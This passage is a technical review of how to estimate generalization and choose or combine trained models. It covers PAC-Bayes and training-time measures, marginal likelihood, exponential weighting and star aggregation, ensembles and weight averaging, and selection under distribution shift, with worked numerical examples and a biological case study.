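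The PAC-Bayes measures were steadier under these changes. But one of the best gave nearly the same values on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors on the three datasets were clearly different.

Zhang and Louis also proved that two different training runs can produce networks with identical predictions at every step but very different weights. This applies to networks whose output does not change when their weights are multiplied by a constant, as happens with some kinds of normalisation. One run uses a fixed learning rate and weight decay, and the other uses an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching weight decay that varies over time. A measure that depends on the size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude between the two networks.

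*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that, for networks large enough to fit arbitrary labels, no bound that uses only the training set and the trained network can be close to the true gap for every possible population.

Suppose a bound on the gap depends only on the network and its training set, and must hold for every population. Take a network that classifies all its training images correctly, with ten classes. In one imaginary population it also classifies every other image correctly, so its gap is zero. In another, the labels of all other images are random, so it is wrong on 90% of them and its gap is 0.9. The bound has the same value for both populations, so it must be at least 0.9, which makes it useless for the first.

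Real images are not labelled at random, so the theorem does not rule out a measure that works well on ordinary data. But such a measure depends on an assumption about the data, and checking that assumption requires held-out examples.

### Recent measures

*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) proposes a measure based on the gradient of each training example, which gives the direction in which that example would move the weights. It uses the cosine of the angle between this direction and the weights, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

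To save computation they use only the last layer of the network. This also makes the measure easier to interpret. If that layer has no constant terms and there are two classes, some algebra reduces the cosine to

alignment = margin / (√2 × size of the layer's input × size of the layer's weights).

The measure is then a margin, rescaled so that enlarging the weights does not change it. With more classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the average of all scores, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

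The final score for an epoch (one pass through the training data) is the mean alignment divided by the sum of 1.2 and the excess kurtosis, a statistic that is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few examples have extreme values. With a mean alignment of 0.3, a normal distribution gives a score of 0.25, while an excess kurtosis of 1.8 lowers it to 0.10. A run therefore scores worse when a few unusual examples strongly influence the weights.

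Hölzl and colleagues used the score to decide when to stop training two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, on versions of it with wrong labels, and on ImageNet. Test accuracy matched or beat that of most rules based on validation data. On ImageNet, the score added about 2.5 seconds to each epoch, while evaluating a validation set of 1% of the images took 16 seconds. But the runs without a validation set could train on the images that the others held out, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data. A team with a validation set could also get the benefit of the extra data by retraining on all the images after choosing a stopping point.

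Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, tested a measure on language models of 3 billion parameters. It concerns the matrix that turns the model's final internal vector into a score for every possible next token. If n is the length of that vector,

log-alignment ratio = log_n [size of the output / (size of the matrix × size of the input)],

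where each size is the root mean square of the entries. The ratio is 0.5 when the matrix and its inputs are unrelated, as at the start of training, and 1 when both concentrate on a single direction. Their idea is that a model that has found general patterns uses few directions and one that memorises uses many.

They trained ten models on 2 billion tokens each, using two optimisers, Adam and Muon, on each of five datasets. The datasets ranged from 200 million to 100 billion tokens, so the models trained on the smallest saw it about 11 times. Five of the ten models overfitted: their validation loss reached a minimum and then rose. The ratio fell much faster in those runs. With Muon, it fell by 0.018 on the smallest dataset between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and by 0.003 on the largest. The difference between a run's ratio and that of the run on 100 billion tokens followed much the same curve as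 the gap.

This comparison needs no validation data, but it needs a matching run that does not repeat its text, and a developer with enough fresh text for such a run would normally train on it. The speed of the fall can be measured without a second run, but it is harder to interpret. With Adam, the model trained on 800 million tokens of text had a faster fall than the one with the largest dataset, yet it did not overfit within its 2 billion tokens of training. Shehper and Vaswani take this as a sign that overfitting was near, though it could be a false alarm. They describe their evidence as correlational. Apart from the optimiser, only the amount of text varied, so the experiment does not show whether the ratio could rank candidates with different designs or weight decay.

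Another 2026 measure shows how much the results still depend on the networks tested. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (Florindo and Misturini, 2026) estimates how irregularly the weights change during training. On small image networks, this measure had a Kendall correlation with the gap of 0.68 on CIFAR-10, 0.67 on SVHN and 0.55 on MNIST, compared with 0.61, 0.68 and 0.55 for the best older measure on each dataset. The path norm had a correlation of −0.37 here, but 0.37 in the 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10. Florindo and Misturini report only the overall correlation, which the depth detector can exploit, and did not use their measure to choose a model.

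Most of these tests also drew the new examples from the same population as the training data. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* examines such signals when the population changes.

### Marginal likelihood as a record of learning

The second approach starts from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model has a prior, which assigns probabilities to its parameter settings before it is fitted to data. The marginal likelihood is the probability the model gives to the whole training set, averaged over parameter settings according to the prior. Models with a higher marginal likelihood score better.

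The probability of a sequence of outcomes is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log marginal likelihood = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ given y₁) + … + log p(yₙ given y₁ to yₙ₋₁).

Suppose a model initially treats every value of p, a coin's probability of heads, as equally likely, and updates after each toss. For the sequence heads, heads, tails, it assigns probability 1/2 to the first head, 2/3 to the second and 1/4 to the tail. The product is 1/12, the same as the average of p²(1 − p) over all values of p.

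Each term in the sum is the negative of the cross-entropy on an example that the model has not yet trained on. The marginal likelihood is therefore Blum and colleagues' progressive validation with Bayesian predictions. A model that predicts well after a few examples has small losses on the rest of the sequence, so its marginal likelihood is high. A very flexible model tends to predict badly at first, because its prior gives some probability to many patterns that are not in the data.

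### Adding up the training losses

Calculating a neural network's marginal likelihood exactly would require averaging over all possible weights. Lyle and colleagues showed in 2020 how to estimate it from training losses instead, starting from the sum above. Lyle develops the idea in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*.

1. For each example, draw weights at random from the posterior distribution given the earlier examples, and record the loss on the new example.
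2. Add up these losses over the whole dataset.
3. Reverse the sign of the total.

The estimate is, on average, a little below the log marginal likelihood, because it takes the logarithm of each prediction before averaging, while the log marginal likelihood averages the predictions first. If two draws give the actual outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and its loss is 0.69, but the average of the two losses is 1.20. The estimate therefore penalises a model whose plausible parameter settings disagree with one another. For linear models, gradient descent from suitably randomised starting points can supply the draws.

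In 2021, Ru and colleagues applied a much simpler version to neural architecture search, the automatic comparison of many network designs. They trained each network in the ordinary way for a few epochs and added up its training-batch losses, each recorded before the network updated on that batch. The design with the lowest sum ranks first.

This sum can be less noisy than a validation loss from the same early point in training. The team has 9,000 training examples per epoch and 1,000 validation examples. If the correlation between candidates is again 0.9, the model-specific noise is 0.010 for the validation loss and 0.003 for the average training loss over the epoch. The average also covers many versions of the network, so it smooths out the jumps between updates.

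The tradeoff is that the sum measures something slightly different. As in language-model pretraining, the losses are held-out only during the first epoch, and they come from earlier versions of the network. From the second epoch on, the connection with the marginal likelihood is only an analogy.

Ru and colleagues found that, in several collections of network designs, the sum ranked designs by final test performance better than the alternatives they tried. Adding it to existing search methods made the searches faster or their results better. This is evidence that the sum improves selection, but in their setting computing time was scarce and the networks were not yet fully trained. The team has a different problem, because its 20 candidates are already trained and it has too few labels.

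The sum is also unsuitable for comparing candidates with different regularisation, because the least regularised ones tend to have the lowest training losses. Among Jiang and colleagues' 2,187 networks, those that took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.26. Within groups that differed only in dropout, the correlation was −0.86. The correlations were negative because the settings that slowed the fit also reduced overfitting.

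Two other methods score examples before the model has memorised them. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* follows language models during fine-tuning on mathematical problems. It measures a model's accuracy on the training problems before the model starts to copy the training solutions step by step, and finds that this accuracy predicts performance on test problems well.

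Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, apply leave-one-out inside a single training batch. They treat each of the b examples in the batch as a test example for an update computed from the others. For one weight, the average benefit to the left-out example is proportional to

μ² − σ²/(b − 1),

where μ is the mean gradient over the batch and σ² is its variance between examples. If the result is negative, the examples disagree so much that the update would probably not help on new data. With 32 examples and σ = 1, the mean gradient must exceed 0.18 in size. Litman and Guo use this rule to decide which weights to update, so it changes training and does not rank finished candidates.

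### The average of a learning curve or its end

The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training set was under the prior, whereas a team choosing a model wants to know how well the fitted model will predict the next example. Lotfi and colleagues argued in 2022 that this difference matters for model selection, and showed cases in which models with a higher marginal likelihood did worse on new data.

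The two candidates from the discussion of retraining show how this can happen. With n training examples, the strongly regularised candidate has an excess loss of 0.021 + 8/√n and its rival has 10/√n. After 10,000 examples the rival is slightly better, with 0.100 against 0.101. But the marginal likelihood adds up the losses at every training size from the first example, and the average excess loss over those 10,000 examples is 0.181 for the regularised candidate and 0.200 for the rival. If the loss is cross-entropy, the log marginal likelihood is about 190 higher for the regularised candidate, more than four times the standard error of the difference, even though that candidate is the worse model after 10,000 examples.

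The prior can cause a similar problem. Suppose two models estimate an average from 10,000 observations with variance 1, and the true average is 0. One model's prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the other's has a standard deviation of 100. Their final estimates are almost identical, but the second model's marginal likelihood is 100 times lower because its first predictions were so vague.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It adds up only the terms for the later data, so the early examples train the model without counting towards its score. In the example with two priors, leaving out the terms for the first 100 observations reduces the difference in log marginal likelihood from 4.6 to 0.005.

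Fong and Holmes had already proved a result in 2020 that partly defends the marginal likelihood. Its logarithm, divided by the number of examples, equals a cross-validation score with log loss, averaged over every possible size of the held-out part and every way of choosing it. The marginal likelihood therefore measures performance on unseen data, but it gives the same weight to models trained on 10 examples as to models trained on 9,990. They too suggested leaving out the scores from an initial period of training.

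There is also evidence that the marginal likelihood can track test error across large differences between problems. Zhang and Louis compared the fragile measures with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, which is a marginal likelihood. The bound was close to the test error, ranked the three image datasets correctly by difficulty, and fell with more data at about the right rate. However, the bound does not depend on how the network was trained, so it cannot help in choosing a learning rate or a stopping point.

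Choosing how many early examples to leave out of the conditional score involves the same trade-off as choosing the size of a hold-out set. To rank the two candidates with crossing learning curves correctly, the team would have to leave out about the first 9,000 examples. The average excess losses over the last 1,000 are then 0.1031 and 0.1026, which is the right order, but the standard error of the comparison is 0.014, about 30 times the difference.

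## Combining models and evidence instead of picking one winner

Every procedure described so far ends with one model. Better estimates can make that choice more accurate, but they can't by themselves remove the extra error that comes from keeping only one model. For squared loss, statisticians have proved that any rule that keeps a single model can do much worse than a rule that averages the models' predictions.

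### The cost of keeping one model

Suppose a team has M candidates and m validation examples. For a combination of models, regret is the combination's test loss minus the test loss of the best single candidate, so it can be negative. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by Mirror Averaging*, proved two results for squared loss:

- For any rule that keeps one candidate, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least a constant times √(ln M / m).
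- Under general conditions, a suitable weighted average of the candidates has an expected regret of at most a constant times ln M / m.

With 20 candidates and 1,000 examples, the two expressions are 0.055 and 0.003, ignoring constants. Quadrupling the data halves the first and quarters the second. *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting* (Rigollet and Tsybakov, 2012) gives a version that explicitly covers rules that add a complexity penalty to the loss, so penalties like those in Mallows' Cp and AIC do not help.

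In the proof's hard problem, one candidate is slightly better than the rest, by (σ/2)√(ln M / m), where σ is the noise per example. With σ = 1 and independent errors, that is 0.027 for the team's numbers. The luckiest of the other 19 candidates gains about 0.058 from noise, so it usually scores better than the truly best one on the validation set.

Averaging two models can give a lower loss than choosing either one. In one example, every outcome is +1 or −1, and the true mean is 0.1. One candidate always predicts +1 and the other always predicts −1. Under squared loss, the best possible prediction is 0.1, and the candidates' excess losses are 0.9² = 0.81 and 1.1² = 1.21. Their average predicts 0, so its excess loss is only 0.1² = 0.01.

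If the true mean of the outcomes is 0.1, the mean of 100 validation examples has a standard error of 0.1 and is negative in about 16% of samples. In those samples, a team that keeps the candidate with the lower validation loss picks the wrong one and adds 0.40 to its loss, so its expected regret is 0.063. Always favouring +1 would not help, because that rule would fail if the true mean were −0.1. With m validation examples and a true mean of 1/√m, the chance of a wrong choice stays at about 16% however large m is. A wrong choice adds 4/√m to the loss, so the regret shrinks only as 1/√m.

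The average does well because of an identity for squared loss:

loss of the average = average loss of the models − variance of their predictions.

Here the average excess loss is 1.01 and the variance of the predictions is 1, so the equal average has an excess loss of 0.01. But equal weights are not always best. If the true mean were 0.9, the +1 predictor would have an excess loss of 0.01 and the equal average would have 0.81. The weights therefore have to depend on the validation data.

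### Exponential weighting

The best-known method gives each candidate a weight that falls exponentially with its total validation loss.

1. Add up each candidate's losses over the m validation examples.
2. Divide each total by a constant T, called the temperature, and take the exponential of its negative.
3. Divide the results by their sum, so that the weights add up to one.
4. Predict with the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

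Suppose 55 of the 100 outcomes in the example are +1. The total losses are 180 for the +1 predictor and 220 for the −1 predictor. With T = 16, the weights are 92% and 8%, and the combination predicts 0.85.

Rigollet and Tsybakov show that these weights minimise the weighted average of the validation losses plus T/m times a penalty for departing from equal weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A low temperature T therefore gives almost the same result as picking the winner, and a very high one gives nearly equal weights.

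For years, proofs of the fast rate without special assumptions covered only a modified method, which computes the weights after each successive example and averages them. *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) solved an open problem by proving that the plain method also reaches the fast rate. If outcomes and predictions lie in a range of width b, any temperature T of at least 4b² gives an expected regret of at most T ln M / (m + 1). To keep the fast rate, T must not keep growing with m.

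The constants matter at the team's scale. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the bound for plain exponential weighting is 0.048 with 20 candidates and 1,000 examples. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (Audibert, 2010) gives an explicit worst case for rules that keep one model, which is 0.032 here. The exponential weighting bound falls below that worst case only with about 2,300 examples or more. The modified method's bound is 0.024, so it certainly has a better worst case than keeping one model, even with 1,000 examples.

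Exponential weighting does well on average but can do badly on an unlucky sample. With the same two predictors, 10,000 examples and a true mean of 0.01, the weights go almost entirely to the −1 predictor in about one sample in ten, and the regret exceeds 0.03. The average regret stays low because the method mixes the two predictors and gains a great deal in samples where the outcomes nearly balance. Audibert proved in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule* that the modified method has the same weakness.

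### The star algorithm

Audibert's star algorithm reaches the fast rate both on average and with high probability. It mixes at most two candidates.

1. Find the candidate with the lowest validation loss, the leader.
2. For each other candidate, find the mixture of it and the leader that has the lowest validation loss.
3. Keep the best of these mixtures.

Step 2 has an exact solution, which Gaïffas and Lecué (2009), in *Hyper-sparse optimal aggregation*, write out. Let δ be the amount by which the other candidate's validation loss exceeds the leader's, and D the average squared difference between their predictions. The best weight for the other candidate is

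(1 − δ/D) / 2, or zero if δ is larger than D.

The mixture then lowers the validation loss by (D − δ)²/(4D). If the leader's loss is 0.400, the other candidate's is 0.410 and D is 0.05, the other candidate gets a weight of 40% and the mixture has a loss of 0.392. A worse model is therefore useful whenever its difference from the leader, D, is larger than the gap between their losses, δ.

Gaïffas and Lecué proved that the smallest mixture that can guarantee the fast rate has two models. Their method uses half the validation data to discard clearly worse candidates and the other half to choose the mixture. Audibert's method needs no split and no temperature, but the constant in its bound is so large that the bound guarantees nothing at 1,000 examples. He attributes the large constant to the proof, not the algorithm.

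The star algorithm can also mix candidates when the better one alone would do best. Suppose each outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One candidate always predicts 0.5, and the other predicts 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest. Their test losses are 0.25 and 0.5, so even a small validation set identifies the better one. The star algorithm still gives the worse candidate a little weight in about half of all samples, because chance makes the mixture look slightly better on the validation set. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, calculate that its expected regret is exactly 1/(8m), where m is the number of validation examples.

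They recommend Q-aggregation, which chooses the weights that minimise the average of two terms, the validation loss of the combined prediction and the weighted average of the candidates' own losses. The first term favours combining models that disagree, and the second penalises giving weight to bad ones. The table gives the expected regret on the two problems with 100 validation examples.

| Rule | +1 and −1, true mean 0.1 | 0.5 and a worse rival, coin-toss outcomes |
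|---|---|---|
| Keep the lower validation loss | 0.06 | below 0.0001 |
| Exponential weighting, T = 4b² | −0.29 | below 0.0001 |
| Star algorithm | −0.80 | 0.0013 |
| Q-aggregation | −0.76 | below 0.0001 |

### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem covers the worst case, and the worst problem changes with the amount of data. In the example with two predictors, the true mean has to shrink from 0.1 to 0.01 as the validation set grows from 100 to 10,000 examples. For a fixed set of candidates, Høgsgaard and colleagues show that the chance of keeping an inferior one falls exponentially with m. When outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, this chance is at most M exp(−Δ²m/8), where Δ is the gap in test loss between the best candidate and the next best. The team is still far from the point where this chance is small, because its candidates differ by about as much as the noise.

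The loss must also be curved, so that averaging two predictions gives a lower loss than the average of their losses. Lecué's *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* shows that the best rate changes sharply across a range of losses. For classification error and the hinge loss (which rises in a straight line), no method can guarantee a better rate than √(ln M / m), and keeping the model with the lowest validation loss achieves it. For losses with more curvature, the best rate is ln M / m, and combining models is necessary to reach it. Cross-entropy has enough curvature, and Audibert's worst case for rules that keep one model applies to it.

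Combining classifiers can still improve accuracy, but the identity no longer guarantees that the ensemble does at least as well as its average member. If three classifiers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. In the worst case, their errors overlap so that two of the three are wrong on 45% of examples, though not always the same two, and the vote is right only 55% of the time.

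Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, combined linear regression models to make better use of small gaps between them. Ordinary cross-validation may need the best model to lead by about 1/√m. Their method repeatedly narrows the set of plausible candidates around a combined prediction and needs a lead of only about ln M / m. They also proved that no method can reliably exploit a much smaller lead.

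### Averaging the team's models

Suppose the team's loss is squared error and its prediction errors are roughly normal. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1, its average is about 0.71. If the losses of two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the average squared difference between their predictions is about 0.07. We can calculate the gain from averaging predictions using this difference, the earlier noise and spread of 0.01, and the average candidate's excess loss of 0.105.

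| What the team uses | Models run per prediction | Gain over the average candidate | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest validation loss | 1 | 0.013 | 0.092 |
| The truly best candidate | 1 | 0.019 | 0.087 |
| Equal average of the four lowest | 4 | 0.036 | 0.069 |
| Equal average of all 20 | 20 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

Averaging four models does better than a perfect choice of one, and better than the 0.085 that five-fold cross-validation achieved with 101 training runs. The result depends heavily on how much the candidates disagree. If the correlation were 0.99, averaging all 20 would gain only 0.003, while picking the winner would gain 0.018. The two gains are equal at a correlation of about 0.95.

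Benchmarks show the same dependence. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predicting from tables, found that ensembles containing several families of models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, strongly outperformed any single family. Models within a family are more alike. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways to combine six neural networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. On 153 classification tasks, the best of these raised accuracy by 0.18% over the best single model but used 253 times as much computation. Three of the others were significantly worse than that model. The networks mostly failed on the same examples. The average pair scored 0.961 on a statistic that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for the closest possible association.

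*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tested models on outcomes that followed exact formulas without noise. For all but one model type, combining differently tuned versions of the same model brought no measurable improvement, because the versions had converged on the same function.

Most of these studies used greedy selection, which starts with the best model and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the validation score of the average. Tanna and colleagues recommend it as the default. They also tested a more flexible method, which trains a logistic regression on the models' predictions. Its accuracy was competitive, but it ranked worst among the ensembles on cross-entropy because it made the predicted probabilities too extreme. Greedy selection can still overfit the validation set. The models with the most weight in TabArena's ensembles were not always the best on test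 data, probably because greedy selection favours models that happened to do well on validation data.

The models trained during cross-validation can be combined into an ensemble without further training. *Beyond IID* (2026), another benchmark on tabular data, averages these models instead of retraining one model on all the data. Together, they have learned from every example, and each could use its own held-out fold for early stopping, which is impossible when retraining on everything. With five folds, however, each prediction requires running five models. Earlier work reported gains from retraining, but it compared retraining with a single model trained on 70% of the data, so it doesn't settle whether retraining is better than averaging the fold models.

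### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights of several networks produces a single network, so a prediction takes no more compute than it would with one of them. This works only when the networks are closely related, such as checkpoints from one run or models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Separately trained networks may order their hidden units differently, which makes the average of their weights meaningless.

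Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2025), in *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images*, tested two kinds of model soup on photographs of 17 Vietnamese cultural traditions. They saved the best checkpoints from a training run, judged by validation loss, accuracy and F1. A uniform soup averages the weights of all the saved checkpoints. A greedy soup starts with the best checkpoint and tries adding each of the others to the average, keeping it only if validation accuracy does not fall.

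Tran and colleagues' larger network had an accuracy of 71.43% without averaging, 72.36% with the uniform soup and 72.23% with the greedy one. This is weak evidence for averaging, because the larger gain amounts to seven of the 749 test images and they used test scores to choose which checkpoints to report.

### Combining two estimates of the same loss

A team that must deploy one model can combine evidence about each candidate instead of combining the candidates. Some models have both a validation loss and an estimate from training data, such as generalised cross-validation. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives each a weight proportional to the inverse of its error variance. Write s₁ for the model-specific error of the validation loss and s₂ for that of the training-side estimate:

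weight on the validation loss = (1/s₁²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

error variance of the combination = 1 / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

With s₁ = 0.01 and s₂ = 0.02, the weights are 80% and 20%. A candidate with a validation loss of 0.410 and a training-side estimate of 0.430 gets a combined estimate of 0.414.

If both errors are 0.01, the weights are equal and the combined error is 0.007. Selection efficiency rises from 71% to 82%, the same as it would be with 2,000 validation examples. The team doesn't lose any training data, so the chosen model's expected excess loss falls from 0.092 to 0.090. If the training-side estimate had an error of 0.02 instead, efficiency would rise only to 75%.

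The errors are independent when the estimates come from separate examples, as with the team's 1,000 validation and 9,000 training examples. Two estimates from the same training data would share much of their error, so treating them as independent would give them too much weight.

The team can estimate s₂ from its own results by subtracting the training-side estimate from the validation loss for each candidate. The variance of these differences across candidates is s₁² + s₂², and any constant bias drops out. With only 20 candidates, the estimated variance has a standard error of about a third of its value.

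A bias that differs between architectures does not cancel when candidates are compared. Suppose ten candidates have one architecture and ten have another, and the training-side estimate is too low by an extra 0.02 for one architecture. With equal weights, the combined estimate wrongly favours every candidate of that architecture by 0.01, and the efficiency falls from 82% to about 76%. If the extra bias is 0.04, the efficiency is about 69%, slightly worse than using the validation loss alone. Such biases are likely for neural networks, where measures that worked at one depth failed at another.

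To correct this, the team can average the differences between the two estimates within each architecture and subtract that average from the architecture's training-side estimates. The training-side estimates then mainly help rank candidates within an architecture, and the comparison between architectures rests on the validation data. In the example, the estimated difference in bias between the architectures has a standard error of about 0.006, so the correction is worthwhile for a bias of 0.04 but would add mostly noise for one of 0.002.

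*TabPack* (2026) trains many small neural networks with different settings and builds a greedy ensemble from them. On TabArena's classification tasks, where validation sets are small, choosing the members by training loss worked better than choosing them by validation performance. This is a much cruder use of training data than inverse-variance weighting, and it would fail if some networks had fitted far more noise than others.

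### Rescoring the finalists

If the team can obtain another 1,000 labelled examples, it can score the leading candidates again. It should rank them by their average loss over all 2,000 examples, because the original scores are still informative. If it rescores only the top five, the efficiency is between 71% and 82%. Rescoring fewer candidates saves computation, most of all for language models, but it doesn't save labels, because every candidate can be scored on the same examples.

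The winner's curse is much weaker on the new examples, but it is still present if they helped decide the winner, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance requires further examples.

A different validation sample can also change which model looks better. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), which presents a method for choosing sets of model settings for tabular data, describes a case where one setting beats another by a single point on one validation sample and could lose on the next. The method redraws the validation split many times and favours settings that do well across the redraws.

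### The one-standard-error rule

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone proposed a different way to handle close results in their 1984 book on decision trees. Their rule is to find the model with the lowest cross-validated loss, add one standard error to that loss, and keep the simplest model whose loss is below the total.

The result depends heavily on the choice of standard error. In the team's case, a single validation loss has a standard error of 0.032, more than twice the standard deviation of the 20 validation losses, so about 13 of the 20 candidates fall within one standard error of the best. If simplicity is unrelated to test loss among them, the simplest gains only about 0.004 over the average candidate, compared with 0.013 for the candidate with the lowest validation loss. The standard error of the difference between two candidates is 0.014. Using it instead leaves about four candidates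 and an expected gain of 0.010.

The rule makes sense when a simpler model has advantages that the loss does not measure, such as needing fewer inputs or running faster. It also suits a team that wants to know which variables matter, since cross-validation tends to keep slightly overfitted models. If prediction is all that matters, the team should keep the winner or, if it can run several models, average the candidates it cannot tell apart.

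## When the validation data or test does not match deployment

Rescoring the finalists on another 1,000 examples reduces the noise, but this helps only if the new examples come from the population on which the model will be used. A laboratory might validate a model on families of molecules it has already measured and then use it to search new families. More validation data from the measured families would then give a more precise estimate of the loss on those families, not on the new ones.

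### Rank transfer

A mismatch between validation and deployment does not always lead to a worse choice. Suppose three candidates have validation losses of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45, and deployment losses of 0.70, 0.73 and 0.80. Deployment is much harder, but the first candidate is still the best. If the deployment losses were instead 0.44, 0.41 and 0.43, deployment would be about as hard as validation, but choosing the first candidate would give a selection regret of 0.03.

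Model selection depends on rank transfer, which is how well the order of candidates on validation data matches their order in deployment. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* measures it as the Spearman correlation between validation and deployment losses. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

The earlier formula for selection efficiency extends to this case. Let ρ be the correlation between the candidates' true losses on the validation population and their true losses in deployment. If both are normally distributed,

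selection efficiency in deployment = ρ × t/√(t² + s²),

where t is again the spread of the candidates' test losses and s the model-specific noise. More validation data reduces s, which brings the second factor closer to one, but it does not change ρ. The table gives the efficiency for the team's 20 candidates, with t = 0.01.

| Correlation ρ | 1,000 validation examples | 4,000 validation examples | Unlimited |
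|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 18% | 20% |

A few labelled examples from deployment can therefore be as useful as a large mismatched validation set. If each example is equally noisy, 1,000 mismatched examples are as useful as about 390 deployment examples when ρ is 0.75, but only about 20 when ρ is 0.2.

In one experiment from the same study, making the deployment set harder did not make the validation ranking less reliable. For a drug-response task, the researchers moved the examples that every trained model found hard into the deployment set and the easy ones into the validation set. They expected this to make validation fail, but rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and to 0.71 in another. The models mostly struggled with the same examples, so moving those examples raised every model's deployment loss by a similar amount.

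### Choosing among 48 networks for biological tasks

The study's main experiments covered eight conditions. In five, models predicted either how easily drug-like molecules pass through a layer of cells or how readily they dissolve in fat. In two, models predicted how well variants of a protein function. In the last, models predicted how cancer cells respond to drugs absent from the training data.

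The researchers trained 48 fully connected networks that differed in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, width and depth, and repeated this 20 or 30 times per condition with new settings and seeds. Every network trained for 100 epochs without early stopping, which would have used the validation data a second time.

Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the five molecular conditions. It was 0.72 even on the one the researchers had designed to make validation fail, where the validation molecules were similar to the training ones and the test molecules had unfamiliar core structures. Rank transfer was 0.19 for drug response, 0.01 for the protein task Amylase and −0.10 for the protein task Hydrophobic Core.

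The researchers had expected a score of network activity, computed from the training data, to become more useful as rank transfer fell. The score averages the squared outputs of the hidden units in each layer, then over layers, and takes the highest value over several batches of training examples. The idea comes from sharpness measures. With squared error and a linear output layer, the curvature of the loss in that layer's weights depends only on the activations entering it, so low activity implies low curvature.

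The proof covers the last hidden layer, but it does not guarantee a correct ranking. With one output and n training examples, the curvature lies between the unscaled activity divided by n and the unscaled activity itself. With 1,000 examples that is a thousandfold range, so the less active of two networks can easily have the higher curvature.

The next table gives the median squared error in deployment for four conditions, after the researchers removed networks that had largely stopped responding to their inputs. The combined rule ranks the candidates by validation loss and by activity, adds the two ranks, and picks the candidate with the lowest total.

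| Condition | Rank transfer | Random choice | Lowest validation loss | Lowest activity | Combined rule | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, designed mismatch | 0.72 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| Drug response | 0.19 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.667 |
| Amylase | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.34 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core | −0.10 | 23.05 | 22.92 | 22.81 | 23.49 | 20.58 |

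On the molecules, choosing by validation loss gave about 69% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, close to the rank transfer of 0.72. On Hydrophobic Core it gave about 5%, even though the best candidate was clearly better than the rest.

Comparing the rules' medians over replications can mislead, because a comparison is fair only within one set of 48 networks. On the molecules, the combined rule's median is 0.017 better than that of validation alone, but the typical improvement within a replication was only 0.0004. Adding the activity score did the most harm on Hydrophobic Core, where validation most needed improvement. The combined rule was worse than validation alone there in 20 replications and better in five.

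Activity was, however, correlated with the generalisation gap in some conditions. After the researchers controlled for learning rate, width and depth, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.35 on the molecular conditions, 0.56 on Amylase, about zero for drug response and −0.30 on Hydrophobic Core. Even where the correlation was positive, the score did not account for differences in training loss. The usual measures of curvature had near-zero or negative correlations with the gap.

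### Collapsed networks

Before the researchers removed any networks, choosing by activity beat choosing by validation loss on Amylase in all 20 replications. The networks chosen by activity had a median deployment error of 1.145, compared with 2.54 for those chosen by validation loss.

The chosen networks had collapsed. In a typical one, 99.8% of the hidden units output zero on every training example checked, so the network gave almost the same prediction for every protein. The networks' error was the same as that of always predicting the training average. That strategy does well on Amylase by squared error, but it is useless to a laboratory choosing which variants to make. In 14 of the 20 replications, the predictions were exactly constant, so they could not be used to rank the variants.

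ReLU networks without normalisation layers are prone to this failure, and 24% of the Amylase candidates gave constant predictions. A rule that rewards low activity favours such networks. When the researchers excluded every network with more than half its units inactive, the advantage shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. This check needs only training data, so anyone can apply it before deployment. However, the researchers chose the threshold of one half after seeing the Amylase result.

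### When deployment prefers different settings

On Hydrophobic Core, the training and validation data contained only variants of below-median quality, and every variant in deployment was better than all of them. The best network in deployment was wider and less regularised than the one chosen by validation, and was trained with about twice the learning rate. Among networks of one fixed size, those with sharper minima did better in deployment, the opposite of what the theory behind the activity score predicts.

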